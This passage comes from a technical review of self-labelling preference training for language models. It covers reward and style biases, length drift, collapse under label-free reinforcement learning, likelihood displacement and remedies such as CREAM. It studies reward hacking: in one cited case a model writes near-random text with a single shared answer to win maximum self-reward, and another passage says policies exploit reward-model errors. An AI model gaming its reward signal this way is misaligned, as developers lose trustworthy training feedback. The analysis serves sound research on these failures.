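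A policy that ranks a mix of human-written and model-written responses may therefore rank the human ones lower, whichever model wrote the others. This evidence comes from short descriptions and fairly old models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, so the effect could be quite different in size for current models answering ordinary requests.

The implicit reward has an authorship bias of its own when the reference model wrote one of the responses. Its average over the policy's own responses is never negative, which also helps to explain its length bias. Its average over the reference model's responses is never positive:

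$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\hat r) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \leq 0$$

The policy's own responses get a higher implicit reward on average, even if training has made them worse. Ranking a mix of old and new responses by implicit reward may therefore sort them largely by which model wrote them.

Self-preference can also enter through the seed labels. GPT-4 wrote some of the UltraFeedback responses that it scored. If the dataset sampled its 17 models equally, GPT-4 rated its own response alongside three others for about 24 percent of the instructions. Any favouritism would bias the preference labels, and therefore the implicit rewards of policies trained on them.

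On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline. If it favours its own text, that would lower the win rate of every model tested, so comparisons between training methods would remain roughly fair.

### Style bias in reward models

A separate reward model doesn't write the responses that it scores, but it can still favour some models' styles. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on 4,800 responses to real users' prompts. They used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to measure style. For each language model $m$, they calculated

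$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y \mid x)$$

where $s_m$ is the response's log-probability under model $m$ divided by its length in bytes. Much as the implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, this measure subtracts what the other language models find predictable. A high value means that the response is unusually typical of model $m$.

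If style didn't affect a reward model's scores, they should be unrelated to this measure. Every reward model's scores correlated weakly with it. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude and reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for particular language models. Those larger correlations correspond to 4 to 16 percent of the variation in how the reward model ranked responses. Newer reward models such as Skywork-Reward-V2 were about as sensitive as the old DeBERTa one. The analysis doesn't control for quality, so some responses may have scored well because the models that write in that style also give better answers.

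These correlations don't establish that a reward model favours the style of the language model it was built from, but Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. Developers often build the reward model and the policy from closely related models, as Dong and colleagues did with Llama-3-8B. The reward model may then share some of the policy's bias towards familiar text, making it a less independent labeller than it appears.

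Reward models also respond to more obvious features of style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports an 89.5 percent preference for structured responses in tests of reward models and prompted judges, and traces such biases partly to the reward models' training data. Fein and colleagues found that reward models picked the correct answer 22.6 percent less often when it began by admitting uncertainty. Several newer models had overcorrected for length and too often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

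Fein and colleagues reduced length and uncertainty biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation of a response. They class sensitivity to a particular model's style as hard to correct this way, because it is too entangled with the signals the reward model uses to judge quality.

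## What happens over repeated rounds of self-labelling, and which remedies work?

In repeated self-labelling, each round's policy writes and labels the data that trains the next. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran such a loop for five rounds with a Llama-3 model. In each round the policy wrote five responses to each prompt, ranked them by implicit reward, and trained with DPO on the best and the worst. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks of science, common sense and school mathematics rose from 80.2 to 81.0 percent in the first round, then fell in every later round, reaching 68.6 percent after the fifth.

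### How one wrong preference spreads

Training on wrong labels can remove the comparisons needed to correct them. Suppose a policy pads half of its answers, and the labeller wrongly prefers padding. If each training pair contains two random responses, half of the pairs contain one padded and one concise answer, and the padded answer wins every time. If training then raises the share of padded answers to 80 percent, only 32 percent of the pairs in the next round are mixed, and in 64 percent both answers are padded. At a 95 percent share, fewer than one pair in ten contains a concise answer, so even a perfect labeller would have few chances to correct the error.

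Training also changes the labeller. Making padded answers more likely raises their implicit reward, so in the idealised case the policy both generates more padding and prefers it more strongly when labelling. A prompted self-judge is affected less directly, because DPO on responses changes its verdicts only through the weights that responding and judging share.

Random labelling mistakes do less harm than systematic ones, since they partly cancel. But Wang, He and colleagues point out that a hard label trains the policy to favour one of two responses even when they are equally good. The policy can then learn whatever small bias decided the label.

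### Responses that keep getting longer

If length helps a response win, training raises the average length. The next round's samples vary around the new average, and the longest ones win again. This can continue however long the responses become, because each response is ranked only against others for the same prompt.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured answer length over four rounds in which Llama-3.1-8B was prompted to judge its own answers. The average AlpacaEval 2 answer grew from 1,324 characters to 1,567, 1,789, 1,865 and then 1,882. The length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7 to 19.9 percent, so the answers probably improved as well. SPA's answers, labelled by implicit reward, grew much faster, roughly tripling in length by the second round of self-labelling.

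Other likelihood signals affect length differently. He, Zuo and colleagues compared five label-free rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Rewarding a response's total probability made responses shorter. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token made them repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict. DPO labels based on raw or per-token log-probability would favour short or repetitive responses, respectively. A length penalty such as DICE's corrects the drift only if the developer has correctly guessed whether responses will grow or shrink.

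### Growing confidence without growing accuracy

Wang, He and colleagues prove that the training loss falls from round to round, though their proof treats the pairs as fixed and each round actually brings new ones. In each round, the policy picks the labels that give it the lower loss, and training on those labels lowers the loss further. The same argument holds when the labels are wrong, so a falling loss is not evidence that they are accurate.

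Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, provide a case in which both confidence and accuracy are measurable. They trained the Llama-3 8B base model on mathematics problems without using the answers:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and each solution gets one vote for every solution that reaches the same final answer.
2. A solution with the most votes becomes the winner and one with the fewest becomes the loser. In the first round, problems where no answer gets half the votes drop out.
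3. The policy trains on the pair with a weighted DPO loss. The weight is the difference in votes divided by eight, so a pair with six votes against one has a weight of 0.625.
4. An extra term in the loss raises the winner's log-probability directly.
5. The new policy becomes the reference, writes the next solutions and helps to supply new problems.

The vote share is also a likelihood signal, since it estimates the total probability the policy gives to a final answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for a single greedy answer and for the majority answer among eight samples.

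| Rounds | GSM8K, single | GSM8K, majority | MATH, single | MATH, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 61.0 | 71.5 | 17.4 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 70.8 | 19.8 | 24.7 |

After two rounds, single answers were within 1 point of the accuracy of a version trained on the correct answers. The winning answer's share of the votes rose with each round Prasad and colleagues measured, meaning that single answers agreed with the majority more often, but the majority's accuracy stopped improving after the first round.

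This stall doesn't always happen. With Llama-3.1 8B, majority-vote accuracy still rose in the second round, from 72.0 to 75.1 percent on GSM8K and from 27.7 to 30.1 percent on MATH. However, the runs did use some outside labels, because Prasad and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using problems with known answers.

### Collapse in reinforcement learning

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of vote for much longer, with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution that reached the most common answer received a reward of 1. Training updated the model's weights after every 16 problems, and the updated model generated the solutions for the next votes.

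On two training sets, accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at about the level reached by training on correct answers. On a third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75 percent of the final accuracy reached by training on correct answers, and then collapsed. When it collapsed, the model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer for almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 solutions agree.

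The vote doesn't explain why different problems end up with one shared answer, because it compares only answers to the same problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to shared weights, since an update that makes an answer more likely on one task can make it more likely on others. In small test networks, training more tasks together made collapse more common. Removing most of this cross-task effect prevented collapse, and nearly every run collapsed when the effect was added back strongly enough.

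*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reproduces the behaviour in a language model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered each of 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Under label-free reinforcement learning, the model came to give the same letter for most of the questions. A large enough bonus for exploring other answers prevented this. In some runs, a bonus that kept a model's answers varied was too weak to restore variety once the model had collapsed, so collapse seems easier to prevent than to reverse.

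He, Zuo and colleagues report that label-free rewards eventually collapse whatever the training settings, though majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also found that every label-free method it tested eventually collapsed on validation problems. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed immediately, but on two Qwen3 models, training with one label-free reward and stopping early beat training on correct answers.

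Much of this carries over to DPO. Prasad and colleagues' method rewards the same agreement, and a policy that gives one answer to everything would satisfy it just as well. DPO also updates weights that all prompts share. The pace doesn't carry over, because Prasad and colleagues' policy received new labels two or three times, compared with hundreds of times for Shafayat and colleagues' policy. Fully online DPO, with fresh self-labels before every update, would be closer to the reinforcement learning runs.

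### Winners and losers that become alike

DPO learns from the difference between two responses. As training concentrates the policy on fewer kinds of response, its best and worst samples grow more similar, and there is less to learn from. Wang, Wang and colleagues express this as a bound on the part of the DPO gradient that separates winner from loser:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\leq\; K\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

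Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two responses, and $K$ is a constant that depends on the pair. If the representations converge and $K$ doesn't grow, the gradient goes to zero.

In their four-round run with Llama-3.1-8B, the representations did become more similar, and the gap in quality between winners and losers shrank to about a ninth of its initial value. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses in every round, so a change in the policy's own judging can't explain the trend. The gap may have shrunk partly because the policy stopped writing terrible answers, which would be an improvement. Training was also still helping in the fourth round, when the length-controlled win rate rose by 2.4 points.

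Prasad and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice. As their policy became more consistent, all eight solutions it sampled for a question often gave the same answer, which left no losing response to train against. They had to sample eight more at a higher temperature to find one.

### Gains that stop after two or three rounds

Prasad and colleagues' third round added 0.3 points on GSM8K and less than 0.1 on MATH. Training on the majority vote can improve the model only while the vote is more accurate than a single answer. On GSM8K that advantage shrank from 10.5 points after the first round to 7.2 after the second and 6.6 after the third. This resembles Song and colleagues' finding that the generation-verification gap falls close to zero within two or three rounds, although Prasad and colleagues' model kept some of the advantage. The remaining advantage may come from problems where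 no answer gets enough votes to be used in training.

New prompts helped a little. When Prasad and colleagues based the third round on the test questions, still without their answers, GSM8K accuracy rose by 1.4 points instead of 0.3. This gain is adaptation to the test rather than general improvement, but it suggests that the policy could still learn from votes after it had little left to learn from its old problems.

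Training without the lower-rated responses doesn't prolong the gains. Wang, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on only its own highest-rated responses. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7 percent to 9.6 percent after two rounds, then fell to 6.6 percent after four.

The gains also depend on the starting model. *No Free Lunch* (2025) studied reinforcement learning, again not DPO, with rewards computed from the model itself. Early in training, base models improved at least as much as they did with rewards from checkable answers, while instruction-tuned models improved little. SPA showed a similar pattern under DPO, with gains of about 1 point over seed training for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If instruction tuning has already sharpened the model, even the first round of self-labelling can add little.

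### When DPO makes the better response less likely

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the winning response's probability during DPO. The loss allows this if the losing response's probability falls faster. It is most likely when the two responses are similar, because lowering the loser's probability then also lowers the probability of much of the winner's content. Self-labelled pairs become more alike over the rounds, so the risk should grow.

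The lost probability moves to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a simple case in which training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raises the probability of "Yes". In the paper's experiment on unsafe requests, language models wrote their own response pairs, and for more than 70 percent of the prompts both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

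Displacement keeps the two responses in a trained pair in the right order. If the winner's log-probability falls by 2 and the loser's by 6, the winner still has the higher implicit reward. Displacement does harm when the next round compares the winner with a response that gained the lost probability. The following invented example has two refusals and one harmful answer. In the first round, refusal A beats refusal B. In the second, the policy labels its responses by how much the first round changed their log-probabilities.

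| Policy | Refusal A | Refusal B | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| After DPO on A against B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| After an ideal round of self-labelling | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

The first round had the intended effect on the labelled pair, since A went from being as likely as B to seven times as likely. But the harmful answer is now six times as likely as before, so it has the highest implicit reward of the three, although nobody ever preferred it. Raw log-probability would also rank it first. The next round then trains the model to prefer the harmful answer, even though its rise was only a side effect of the first round. An outside labeller would see the harmful answer among the new samples and mark it as worse.

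This follows from the formula, but confirming it would require tracking displaced responses in a real model through a second round of labels. The extra loss term in Prasad and colleagues' method works directly against displacement because it rewards the policy for keeping the winner likely. However, they added it to improve reasoning and did not test its effect on later labels.

### Checking labels against the previous checkpoint

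CREAM's remedy is to trust the labels only as far as successive versions of the policy agree. The current policy and the one before it both rank the same five responses by implicit reward, with the initial model as the reference. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of response pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. If they agree on 8 of the 10 possible pairs, $C$ is 0.8. Each best-against-worst pair then has the loss

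$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

This loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference for the winner equals $C$, so it is a form of label smoothing. SPA fixes the amount of smoothing and applies it to the least certain pairs. CREAM measures the amount again each round and applies it to every pair, so it can't single out doubtful pairs, even though the argument for the method is about those pairs.

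The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks for Llama-3, starting from 80.24 percent.

| Round | Ordinary self-labelling | CREAM | Consistency rate in CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 | 0.81 |

CREAM prevented the steep decline, though it stopped improving after the third round. The first consistency rate is puzzling because a rate below 0.5 trains the policy to mildly prefer the response it labelled as worse, yet accuracy rose. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.73 for the first round, which would make more sense. That round also has no earlier implicit reward to compare with, so CREAM uses the initial model's raw log-probabilities, which often rank responses differently.

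Milder versions of the idea helped less. After two rounds, CREAM scored 83.4 and ordinary self-labelling scored 80.7. Scaling the DPO loss down to a quarter, averaging the rewards of three separately trained policies, and applying a fixed amount of smoothing each gave 81.3. A penalty that limited how far training could separate the two responses gave 81.8. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but CREAM's lead over ordinary self-labelling after five rounds is 14 points.

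### Using old responses as losers

Temporal Self-Rewarding generates training responses with both the current policy and an old checkpoint, the initial model. In each round, the two models each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current policy scores all 14. The current policy's highest-scoring response becomes the winner, and the lowest-scoring response from either model becomes the loser. This keeps the winner clearly better than the loser even when the current policy no longer writes poor answers.

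A second step improves the winners. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which generates seven more responses. If the current policy scores one of them above the winner, that response replaces the winner. The current policy then trains on the improved pairs. Each round trains two models, so Wang, Wang and colleagues compare two rounds of their method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

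The length-controlled win rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 27.9 percent after two rounds, compared with 19.9 percent after four ordinary rounds. Most of the improvement came from using an earlier model's responses as the losers. With that change alone, and no future model, the win rate was 14.4, 21.0, 24.8 and 25.7 percent after rounds one to four. The last round added only 0.9 points, so even with the better contrast between winners and losers, the win rate still levelled off, though at a higher value.

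The method also trains the policy towards whatever distinguishes its new responses from its old ones, including habits unrelated to quality. Answers averaged 2,063 characters after two rounds, longer than after four rounds of the ordinary loop. The future model's responses are used for training only if the current policy rates them highly enough, so the current policy's mistaken preferences persist.

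### What outside evidence adds

Outside evidence helps more when the policy's own labels are poor. Wang, He and colleagues also ran the loop with labels based on InternLM2, a separate reward model, and the correct answers to the training questions. After two rounds with these labels, Llama-3 averaged 82.1 percent, slightly below its score with CREAM. The weaker Llama-2 rose from 49.4 percent to 59.4 with the outside labels, but fell to 40.1 with ordinary self-labelling. CREAM's regularisation prevented that decline, but it raised Llama-2's score only to 50.5 because it couldn't supply information the model lacked.

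An external judge helps only if it judges better than the policy does. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, the 6-billion-parameter judge AutoJ did about as well as self-judging, while its 13-billion-parameter version clearly improved both the ordinary loop and the temporal one. On unfamiliar problems, an external model can be worse than self-labelling. When Prasad and colleagues trained on logic puzzles, one round with labels from the reward model ArmoRM changed accuracy from 11.6 to 11.3 percent, while one round with the policy's own votes raised it to 17.0 percent. Even a good reward model needs monitoring over many rounds, because the policy can learn to exploit its errors.

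Self-labels work well alongside known correct answers. On GSM8K, Prasad and colleagues' policy reached 64.3 percent accuracy after two rounds with known answers, and 66.6 percent when self-labelled problems that the model had written were added. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on a small labelled set that isn't used for training, and stopping when accuracy peaks, which keeps the gains but doesn't extend them. DICE mixes old labelled pairs into each round for a similar reason, though its third round still lowered the AlpacaEval 2 results.

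Few of these remedies have been tested for long. CREAM ran for five rounds of self-labelling. Meta-Rewarding ran for four and trained the judge in the first two. The old-losers half of the temporal method also ran for four rounds, but the full method ran for only two. Prasad and colleagues' method ran for three. Shafayat and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for hundreds of updates and tested early stopping, a curriculum of easier problems, and labels generated in advance by a fixed checkpoint.

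### Errors that every checkpoint shares

CREAM can reduce the harm from labels that change between rounds, but it can't detect a mistake that persists across rounds. If every checkpoint ranks padded answers above concise ones, the consistency rate on those pairs is 1, the same as if the padded answers were better. Any rule that uses only the checkpoints' scores has this problem, because the scores are the same in both cases. Adding checkpoints doesn't help if they all descend from one model and learned from one another's labels.

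CREAM's figures suggest that shared errors are common. In the second round, the two checkpoints agreed on 92 percent of comparisons, but the policy's rankings were correct at most 70 percent of the time on the paper's tests. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the current policy would be wrong on at least 30 percent of them, and the checkpoints would disagree on only 8 percent. Both would therefore make the same mistake on at least 22 percent of pairs, nearly three-quarters of the policy's errors.

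Comparing different signals from one model is more promising than comparing its checkpoints. Song and colleagues found that a model's several ways of assessing a response agree surprisingly little, so prompting the model to judge a response might reveal a mistake that its implicit reward repeats in every round. A disagreement would show that one of the two is wrong, but not which one. Finding an error common to both would still require a person, a checkable answer or an independent judge.
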